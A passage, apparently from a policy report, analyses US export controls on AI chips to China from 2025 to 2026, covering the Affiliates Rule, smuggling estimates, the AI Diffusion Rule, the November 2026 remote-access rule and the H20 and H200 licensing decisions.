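The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a different sort of reason for some of the January 2025 additions, writing that the companies supplied China's public security agencies and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". BIS can thus list a company partly because of its likely dealings with another listed company. If BIS applied that reasoning consistently, each listing would make more of the company's trading partners candidates for listing.

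Two of the red flags that BIS introduced in December 2024 address companies like Nettrix. One is a new customer whose managers or technical leaders have links to a listed organization. The other is a new customer's request for something the seller designed for a company with a footnote 5 designation. Both are harder to apply than a name check because they depend on what the seller remembers or can find out about people.

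### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to some companies that the list does not name. Under the Affiliates Rule, the restrictions automatically apply to a foreign company if listed organizations own at least 50 percent of it, directly or through other companies. BIS wrote that listed organizations could keep creating new companies, and that identifying and adding them had taken "substantial efforts". The Treasury has long used the same test for companies owned by people whose assets it blocks.

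BIS adds the stakes of listed owners together, even if the owners are unrelated. If they face different restrictions, the strictest apply. Suppose Company A, which faces a presumption of denial for all goods, owns 35 percent of Company C, and Company B, which has a milder listing, owns 15 percent. Company C then faces Company A's restrictions, and would even if the stakes were reversed. Footnotes also carry over. If an owner with footnote 4 held only 1 percent of a joint venture and other listed companies held 49 percent, the restrictions on foreign-made goods would apply to the whole venture.

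Exporters are strictly liable under the rule, so a company that supplies a covered subsidiary can face penalties even if it did not know who owned the customer. Under the new Red Flag 29, a seller that knows a listed organization owns part of a customer must find out how much it owns. If the seller can't, it must apply for a license or find an exception, just as it would for the listed owner. A large minority stake or a shared board member does not trigger the rule, but BIS expects the seller to investigate further.

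The rule depends on ownership, not control, as BIS confirmed in guidance summarized in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. Kharon, a company that sells data for sanctions checks, points out that listing a company also covers its subsidiaries but not its parent. Its sister companies are covered only if listed organizations own at least half of them.

### A worked example: UNIC Capital

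SMIC owns 49.5 percent of UNIC Capital, an investment firm that finances Chinese chipmaking. The other large shareholder is Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate. Wise Road Capital, which BIS listed in December 2024, owns 12.6 percent of Unigroup.

The Wire China, writing before the rule came out, put the listed companies' combined share at 55.7 percent. It evidently multiplied the stakes along the chain, which implies that Unigroup owns about 49 percent of UNIC:

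49.5 + (12.6 percent of about 49) = about 55.7 percent

On that basis, the rule would cover UNIC, but the Treasury doesn't multiply stakes. It checks at each level whether restricted owners hold at least half of a company, and if they don't, it ignores that company's stakes further down. The law firm Davis Polk thinks BIS will probably do the same, although BIS has not explicitly said so. Under that method, Unigroup's stake in UNIC doesn't count, because Wise Road owns far less than half of Unigroup. That leaves SMIC's 49.5 percent, which is half a percentage point too low for the rule to cover UNIC.

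The following table compares the two methods for UNIC, BIS's own example and one from Davis Polk:

| Ownership | Share by multiplying | Share that counts | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies own 50% of C; C owns 50% of D | 25% of D | 50% | Yes |
| SMIC owns 49.5% of UNIC; Wise Road owns 12.6% of UNIC's other large shareholder | 55.7% of UNIC | 49.5% | Probably not |
| Listed company A owns 49% of B and 40% of C; B owns the other 60% of C | 69% of C | 40% | Probably not |

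The step-by-step method is easier to apply, but it catches a company in which listed owners have a quarter of the economic interest and can miss one in which they have more than two-thirds. It also lets lawyers structure ownership around a fixed threshold, as Nvidia's engineers designed chips around the chip thresholds. A listed company could sell 1 percent of a subsidiary it half owns, or hold its shares through a partner in which it has 49 percent, without giving up much influence. The red flag for minority stakes would still apply, but a seller that resolved it could ship without a license.

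### How many companies the rule would reach

WireScreen (2025), which sells ownership data on Chinese companies, identified more than 20,000 affected Chinese entities, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the list. That total includes closed companies, so the number that could buy anything is lower. Sayari's *BIS50 Report* (2025) puts the worldwide figure in the tens of thousands. Both firms have a commercial interest in the rule because they sell the kind of screening it would force exporters to buy, but even if their figures are several times too high, the rule still multiplied the number of restricted Chinese companies.

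WireScreen also found that only about a third of the companies on the list have an active subsidiary above the threshold. Most of the growth must therefore come from a few hundred conglomerates with dozens of subsidiaries each.

BIS's estimates for the separate parts of the rule add up to only about 260 extra license applications a year, roughly one for every 80 of the Chinese entities that WireScreen counted. Either most of these companies buy nothing subject to the EAR, or BIS expected exporters to drop them as customers rather than apply for licenses they were unlikely to get.

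### China's response and the suspension

Ten days after the rule took effect, China announced its broadest controls yet on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. The controls added five elements to those that already needed a license. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that they also covered, for the first time, products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The details resembled American law. The controls applied to some foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and they included a 50 percent test for subsidiaries of companies on Chinese control lists.

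China's commerce ministry named the Affiliates Rule among its grievances on 12 October. But China had been licensing other rare earths since April, in a dispute that also involved tariffs and port fees, and its new licensing system was so detailed that it can hardly have been drafted in ten days. The rule may have affected the timing of the new system more than its content.

According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the Trump administration announced on 1 November that it would suspend the rule as part of a trade deal with China. The BIS notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025, after which the restrictions would return automatically. China suspended its October rare-earth controls for the same period. BIS said it would continue to evaluate the risk of diversion, but did not say that the risk had fallen. The suspension released thousands of subsidiaries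 at once, whereas removing a single company from the Entity List requires a unanimous vote of the committee.

In November 2026 the United States and China extended their suspensions by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension until 10 January 2027, and China extended its suspension of rare earth controls until the same date. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China also extended its suspension of export bans on 16 American organizations and attributed the decision to trade talks held in September. China's licensing of seven other rare earths, in force since April 2025, continues. By early December neither government had announced what would follow.

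While the suspension lasts, the "legally distinct" standard applies again, so sellers can supply unlisted subsidiaries as before. Listed companies know which test may return and have had more than a year to rearrange their holdings or stockpile goods.

### Ownership or names

Supporters of the ownership test point out that a company can register a subsidiary in days, while BIS has to find it, gather evidence, win a committee vote and publish a rule. Even a new listing can be incomplete. In 2025 BIS listed Shanghai Suochen, a maker of engineering software, and one of its direct subsidiaries. Kharon then identified several companies a level further down that had done business for years with important military customers, including the People's Liberation Army. An ownership test would have covered them even if BIS did not know they existed.

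The test would also cover companies that pose no evident risk. SMIC owns two private schools, in Beijing and Shanghai, that it founded for its employees' children and that teach American Advanced Placement courses. As wholly owned subsidiaries, the schools would face the same restrictions as SMIC's fabs. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, said in May 2025 that the harm may come from goods going to one division of a company and not to another. A new subsidiary would become restricted without a vote, but BIS can exempt a harmless one only by modifying the parent's entry, which requires a unanimous vote.

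Thea Kendler, another former BIS official, told The Wire China that the government was passing its own work to industry, which was not equipped to do it. The objection is strongest where ownership records are closed or out of date, because a seller is liable for a mistake it may have had no way to avoid. BIS had anticipated the objection, saying that exporters should already be checking ownership under the Treasury's rules. That is a fair expectation of banks and large multinationals, but less so of a small parts supplier that has never dealt with anyone connected to a sanctioned party.

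The new test also applied to the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, because BIS had listed its Chinese owner, Wingtech, in December 2024. A temporary license allowed some trade for about two months. According to Dutch court documents, American officials had warned in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. On 30 September the Dutch government took power over the company's major decisions, but denied acting under American pressure. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers ran short of simple chips that the US controls had never targeted.

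The ownership test would not have covered several of the companies that BIS took longest to reach. Former Sugon executives founded Nettrix, a city government backs SwaySure, and Inspur Group owned only about a third of the publicly traded company that makes most of its servers. BIS would still have had to find each of these companies and add it by name. The test would probably be worth some of the trouble involved if it removed that need.

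## Third countries and remote access to data centers

Two years before the Affiliates Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was already using ownership to decide who could buy AI chips. The October 2022 controls depended on a chip's destination, so a Chinese company could have A100s delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia and run them there without a license. Moving the chips from there to China was illegal but hard to detect. BIS has since extended the chip controls to more countries and, in November 2026, to chips that Chinese companies use without owning or importing them.

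### From China to more than 40 other countries

The US first extended the controls beyond China by privately notifying Nvidia. In August 2023, the company disclosed that the government had told it to get licenses for its best processors for certain customers, including some in the Middle East. Two months later, BIS (2023) made this a general requirement, effective 17 November, and said the purpose was "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies" for the Chinese military.

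The new rule required licenses for advanced chips going to almost every country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. For countries outside the arms-embargoed group, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, BIS presumed it would approve the license. The requirement therefore served mainly to let officials see large orders before they shipped.

The same rule also required a license for sales to any buyer outside the United States whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in a country where sales otherwise needed no license. The requirement stopped Chinese companies from buying through their own foreign subsidiaries without a license, provided the seller knew who owned the buyer.

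Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand belonged to none of the three groups, so a locally owned company there could still buy as many H100s as it could pay for without BIS seeing the order. A local company was now needed both to order chips for smuggling to China and to rent out chips for lawful use from China.

### How many chips reached China

There is no official count of smuggled chips. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely largely on public reports about smuggling. The following month, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia processors had entered China in the three months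 after Washington restricted the H20. It based that figure on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade.

The largest estimate, from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. Much of the evidence for the total is private, but SemiAnalysis also published a check that uses trade statistics.

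The check compares Taiwan's export records, which list the country a server is shipped to, with China's import records, which list the country where it was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China.

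That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because the customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no license. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. The servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server, and the average rose sharply in 2026. They estimate that these servers were worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight AI processors, $11 billion buys about 220,000 processors.

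The price data are fairly strong evidence that AI servers are moving through Southeast Asia to China, but a weaker measure of smuggling, because customs records don't show whether a server was smuggled or contained H200s that the US government had licensed. The figures also omit chips that stay in Malaysia for Chinese customers to rent, and chips that reach China through the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest route.

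Nvidia's reported revenue from Singapore is poor evidence of smuggling, although many commentators have cited it. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but that figure is based on where Nvidia sent its invoices. Goods shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 2 percent of revenue.

Prosecutions give smaller numbers but more detail about how the trade works. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use $390 million worth of servers. The servers had gone on to Malaysia. In November, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that had allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia. In December, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

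In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers in place of the real ones. If the charges are true, this one customer accounted for more than the Financial Times had found in the whole market over three months, and physical inspections, the obvious remedy for smuggling, have already failed once.

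### The AI Diffusion Rule

By January 2025, BIS had concluded that extending controls to one group of countries at a time was not enough. A week before President Biden left office, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license for advanced chips going to any country, with exceptions. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

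The rule in effect sorted countries into three tiers, although BIS did not use that word:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies with headquarters in these countries or the United States could receive chips almost freely.
- The arms-embargoed countries and Macau, for which BIS continued to presume denial.
- Everyone else, about 150 countries, among them India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore and Malaysia. These faced quantity limits.

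BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that it had introduced for single chips and now added up across whole shipments. Each country in the middle tier could receive a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s, or a quarter of the computing power of the Colossus cluster. A country could double its allowance if its government signed an agreement with the United States on security and export controls.

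Two kinds of shipment did not count toward the country limit. The first was orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, about 1,700 H100s, which needed no license. The second was shipments to "validated end users", companies that had applied for approval and had to meet security standards for their buildings, networks and staff. A validated end user based in a middle-tier country could install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. A validated end user based in the United States or an allied country could build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States.

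#### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them needs only enough chips to run the model, so a theft could make years of chip controls irrelevant. The AI Diffusion Rule created the first US export control on model weights, under a new classification, ECCN 4E091. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

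BIS exempted published model weights partly because export law does not normally cover published information. Chinese companies could therefore still download any open model, however capable. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the control would have covered fewer models as open ones improved, making it one of the few parts of the chip controls designed to narrow over time.

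#### Objections

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", and a senior executive at Oracle described it as one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Both companies stood to lose sales, but allied governments also objected. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland, which hosts thousands of American troops, was in the same tier as countries that have no alliance with the United States. Two EU commissioners complained in a joint statement that the rule divided the EU's single market.

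Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that customers in middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if they couldn't count on American ones. In the short run, Chinese suppliers had little to offer them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under Trump, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for China. Smith's argument is stronger for governments planning data centers over ten years, which would have had reason to avoid depending on a yearly decision in Washington.

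Some supporters thought the rule was too loose. The AI company Anthropic backed it but wanted BIS to lower the 1,700-chip allowance, because smugglers could use front companies to place many small orders. Ten front companies in the countries through which chips were already reaching China could have bought 17,000 H100s a year without applying for a license.

### What BIS withdrew in May 2025, and what it kept

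On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would write a replacement. It issued three pieces of guidance the same day. One listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. Another warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors could break US law, because they were probably made with American technology and without the required license. BIS first said this applied to use "anywhere in the world", but softened the wording after China protested.

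On remote access, BIS warned that suppliers might need a license if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would use their chips to train AI models for Chinese companies, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Few suppliers would have known this, so most rentals of computing power remained lawful.

The announcement also left it unclear whether BIS was still enforcing the 2023 headquarters test for the most powerful chips, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved that test into the new worldwide requirement, which BIS was not enforcing. Companies were still asking a year later. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, answered that the test was still enforced because it was older than the rule BIS had stopped enforcing. But BIS told legitimate data center operators that they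 did not have to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice", which suggests that some sellers had read the law the other way and shipped the chips.

### Why renting was lawful

Export law covers the movement of goods, software and technical know-how. When a company in Shanghai rents an H100 in Johor, the chip stays in Johor. The company sends data and a program and gets back results, such as a trained model.

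In a January 2009 advisory opinion on what were then called grid and cloud computing, BIS placed rentals of computing power outside the EAR because the provider sends the user no controlled item. It reaffirmed this position in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* connects these opinions with a similar one on software, in which BIS saw no export when a foreigner used a program on an American server, as long as the user could not download it or receive the code.

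This reading was sensible in 2009, when foreign customers renting servers were mostly hosting websites or running business software. The 2022 controls made the opinion more important because they banned shipping China processors that Chinese companies could still use over the internet. BIS asked for comments on cloud services in October 2023. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it never completed the rule. Even if completed, the rule would have applied to a Malaysian or Indonesian provider only if it was reselling American services.

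Chinese companies used the opening on a large scale. The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers. In November it traced 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 processors, with 2,304 chips, to an Indonesian telecom company that had arranged to rent them to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The seller was part-owned by Inspur, which BIS had put on the Entity List, but each step was apparently legal.

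BIS first dealt with remote users directly in January 2026, in the rule that made it possible to license H200 sales to China. Among other conditions, the rule required Chinese buyers to screen remote users of the chips (BIS, 2026). For ten months, BIS had rules for remote users of licensed chips in China but almost none for a Chinese company renting better chips in Indonesia.

### The rule of November 2026

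In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a draft of the remote-access rule that officials might share with industry as early as September. BIS released the final version on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

#### Five more countries

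Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The choice of the four Asian countries is consistent with the evidence of smuggling. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, though TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance founded, has been planning a very large data center there.

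Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Microsoft can therefore keep building in Malaysia while its Malaysian competitors wait for licenses. The AI Diffusion Rule also favored American companies, but it capped how much they could build abroad, and the new exemption has no cap.

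#### The limit on computing power

The second part of the rule applies worldwide. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Dividing the limit by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data center can provide without triggering the requirement:

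| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Operators usually install H100s in servers of eight, so in practice the limit is 94 servers. The Indonesian deal would have exceeded it almost eightfold. Because the limit is a fixed amount of computing power, it allows fewer chips with each new generation. BIS will have to decide whether to raise it as ordinary business software comes to need more computing power.

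DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. At that rate, a customer limited to 757 H100s would need about five months. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, would take more than ten years at typical efficiency. The limit thus allows a customer to train good models of two years ago but nothing near the current frontier, which fits the rule's stated aim of hindering Chinese companies from training advanced models.

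It is unclear whether the limit applies to each customer of a data center separately or to all customers from the restricted countries combined. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering computing power for "companies" from those countries, which suggests a combined limit. Wiley's summary refers to "an entity", which could mean a separate limit for each customer. In that case, a data center could serve dozens of Chinese companies with 750 H100s each.

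#### Linked data centers

BIS counts "linked data centers" together so that an operator cannot stay within the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's chips over several buildings. Data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

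Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators in ten cities. If the sites are not linked, each stays within the limit, although the company has 7,000 chips in total. It would find it very hard to train one large model on them, because training requires constant communication between chips, and connecting the sites would probably count as linking them. But it could run a finished model at all ten sites, since each can answer its own users' requests without the others. The rule therefore restricts training much more effectively than inference. The 2023 thresholds had the same weakness, as the H20 showed.

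#### Chips already in place

BIS continued to control the movement of chips rather than declaring the rental of computing power itself an export, but it made a planned rental a reason to require a license. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

The license requirement still applies after a chip's first sale. If a Thai company buys processors for local customers and later transfers them to an operator serving Chinese customers, the transfer needs a license, even if the new owner had no part in the original purchase. Installing the chips in a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because BIS does not apply the de minimis rule here.

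The approach is awkward for chips that are already installed, since they are not being moved. Data centers that were serving Chinese companies above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat to their supply of new chips matters more to operators planning to expand than to those that have bought all the chips they want.

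BIS exempted recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so companies such as ByteDance could use them to choose videos for users outside China. These systems run on the same processors as language models. To tell the two uses apart, a data center operator would have to know what its customers' programs do, but cloud providers normally promise not to look at them.

The following table shows how the main cases have changed. It leaves out the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, and assumes that the seller knows the facts:

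| Would a seller need a license to supply H100s? | October 2022 | November 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, for local customers | No | No | Yes |
| American company's data center in Malaysia, for American customers | No | No | No, with reports |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese company in Japan, renting 1,000 to a Chinese company | No | No | Yes |
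| Japanese company in Japan, renting 500 to a Chinese company | No | No | No |

#### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights and several license exceptions, and wrote the 2023 requirements for the three country groups back into the regulations. It also tightened the checks on foundries that make chips for designers in the newly restricted countries.

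When the Trump administration dropped the Biden rule's tiers and quotas, BIS kept one of that rule's broadest provisions. Since January 2025, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips has applied to every destination, whereas the 2023 version was limited mainly to the countries of concern and companies based in embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster lists this worldwide reach among the parts that survive. The new controls depend on it because most AI processors come from Taiwan and may never pass through the United States on their way to Malaysia or Japan.

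### Early reactions

The supply chain reacted before most companies could have applied for a license, and Nvidia had acted even earlier. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported on 7 November that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. This standard was much looser than the one BIS adopted. If revenue is proportional to chips, an operator with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times the new limit.

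According to reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, after the rule came out Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for similar projects. These disruptions also affect companies with no Chinese customers.

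Lawyers have mostly criticized how the rule treats past rentals. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal "significant but contestable." An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion could be accused of violations for conduct that BIS had told the industry was allowed.

Others questioned who had written the rule. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributed it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had also directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The unusual authorship may explain some of the rule's unresolved questions, such as whose use counts toward the limit. It also suggests that the White House no longer trusted BIS to act fast enough. The Information's *Commerce Department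 Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted just before the release that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

Supporters of tighter controls had wanted such a rule for years. In 2024 and again in January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote use. The supporters' best argument is that if a Chinese company may not own 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let it rent them indefinitely. The rule largely removes the difference between owning and renting chips for training.

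Export controls limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips only outside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center on American soil and use it from abroad, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese AI developer that loses its rented cluster in Johor, Malaysia, could look for one in Texas. American authorities could inspect that cluster and shut it down, which they cannot do in Malaysia, but they would need a different law to prevent the rental.

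## Controls that were loosened or suspended

In November 2026 the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent H100s in Malaysia. By then it had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to companies in China. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and faster memory.

US officials also loosened some controls. Between May and November 2025, they declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, withdrew restrictions on chip design software, agreed to license exports of the H20, and suspended the Affiliates Rule. In December they went further and allowed exports of the H200.

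### Chip design software

In late May 2025 BIS sent letters to the three companies that supply most of the world's chip design software, the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA. Engineers use this software to lay out billions of transistors and find errors before manufacturing. BIS already controlled a few specialized programs, such as those for multi-patterning. The letters required a license to export nearly all of the three companies' products to China, including tools for designing simple chips for cars and appliances.

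BIS gave no public reason for the letters restricting software sales, but the timing suggests they were a response to a dispute over rare earths. On 12 May, in Geneva, the United States and China agreed to suspend most of their new tariffs on each other. The United States then accused China of holding back rare-earth exports it had promised, and restricted sales of jet engine parts and ethane in the same weeks as it restricted the software. In London in June, the two sides agreed that the United States would lift these measures as China approved rare-earth shipments. BIS withdrew the software letters on 2 July, about six weeks after sending them.

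Synopsys, which earned about a sixth of its revenue in China, suspended its financial forecasts while the letters were in force. Both the company and the Chinese government wanted the letters withdrawn. The US government withdrew them completely, leaving only the older, narrower software controls in place. But officials who impose a control as a countermeasure expect to lift it, so this reversal is weak evidence about how durable the other controls are.

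### The H20 and the 15 percent share

On 14 July 2025, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to license exports of the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay below the 2023 thresholds. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump a few days earlier. Huang had argued for months that if American companies left the Chinese market, developers there would build on Huawei's chips instead.

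Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the July loosening of the H20 restriction to rare-earth magnets, telling CNBC, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip". In April the government had justified it by citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Officials did not claim in July that this risk had fallen.

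BIS began issuing licenses in August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law behind the export controls forbids BIS from charging for license applications. Nvidia noted in late August that the government had not issued any regulation requiring the payment.

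H20 sales produced little revenue to share. Lutnick had said that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, which Chinese leaders found insulting, according to the Financial Times. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and a 15 percent share of that would be about $7.5 million.

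The April letter stayed in force, so Nvidia still needed a license for every H20 it sent to China. The only change was that BIS had started granting them.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's computing power. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) traces the decision to months of lobbying by Huang and a summit between Trump and President Xi that autumn.

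The official reasons were mainly economic. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Trump said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a press release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected in 2022, under which the United States relaxes controls on older products as its newer ones improve. Trump's announcement mentioned no Chinese concession, although this was by far the largest relaxation of the chip controls.

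### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out the decision on 15 January. It did not change which chips need a license. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that meet both of these limits:

- TPP below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second

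Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 20,920, and has a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The limits are therefore just above the MI325X's figures, much as the 2022 limits matched the A100's. License applications for Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of 36,000, still face a presumption of denial.

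This time a manufacturer gains nothing by designing a chip for China that fits just under the limits. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and total exports of it to China may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A chip sold only in China therefore has an export limit of zero.

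The applicant must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users. Read strictly, the second condition is hard to meet with newly made chips. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so the capacity used to make H200s for China could usually have made better chips for American customers. Chips that Nvidia already had in stock don't raise this problem.

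Buyers that rent out computing power, as Alibaba and Tencent do, also may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any user not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. On a literal reading, it could not do so with a model trained on licensed H200s, though BIS would struggle to find out which chips a given model was trained on.

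#### How the government collects its share

The United States collects the 25 percent fee as a tariff, and the fee does not appear in the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance thresholds. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the tariff applies only if the chips enter the United States.

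Two provisions of the BIS rule require the chips to enter the United States before going to China. An independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment on US territory to confirm its performance. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for exports from abroad, so a direct shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai does not qualify. The chips therefore incur the tariff when they enter the United States. Because the government charges for the import, it avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which had raised doubts about the H20 deal.

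### Approved, but mostly not delivered

BIS approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). If most were H200s, their combined computing power is more than four times that of the 1.3 million H20s that had alarmed critics in 2025, and almost 18 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let Poland or India import over three years without special approval.

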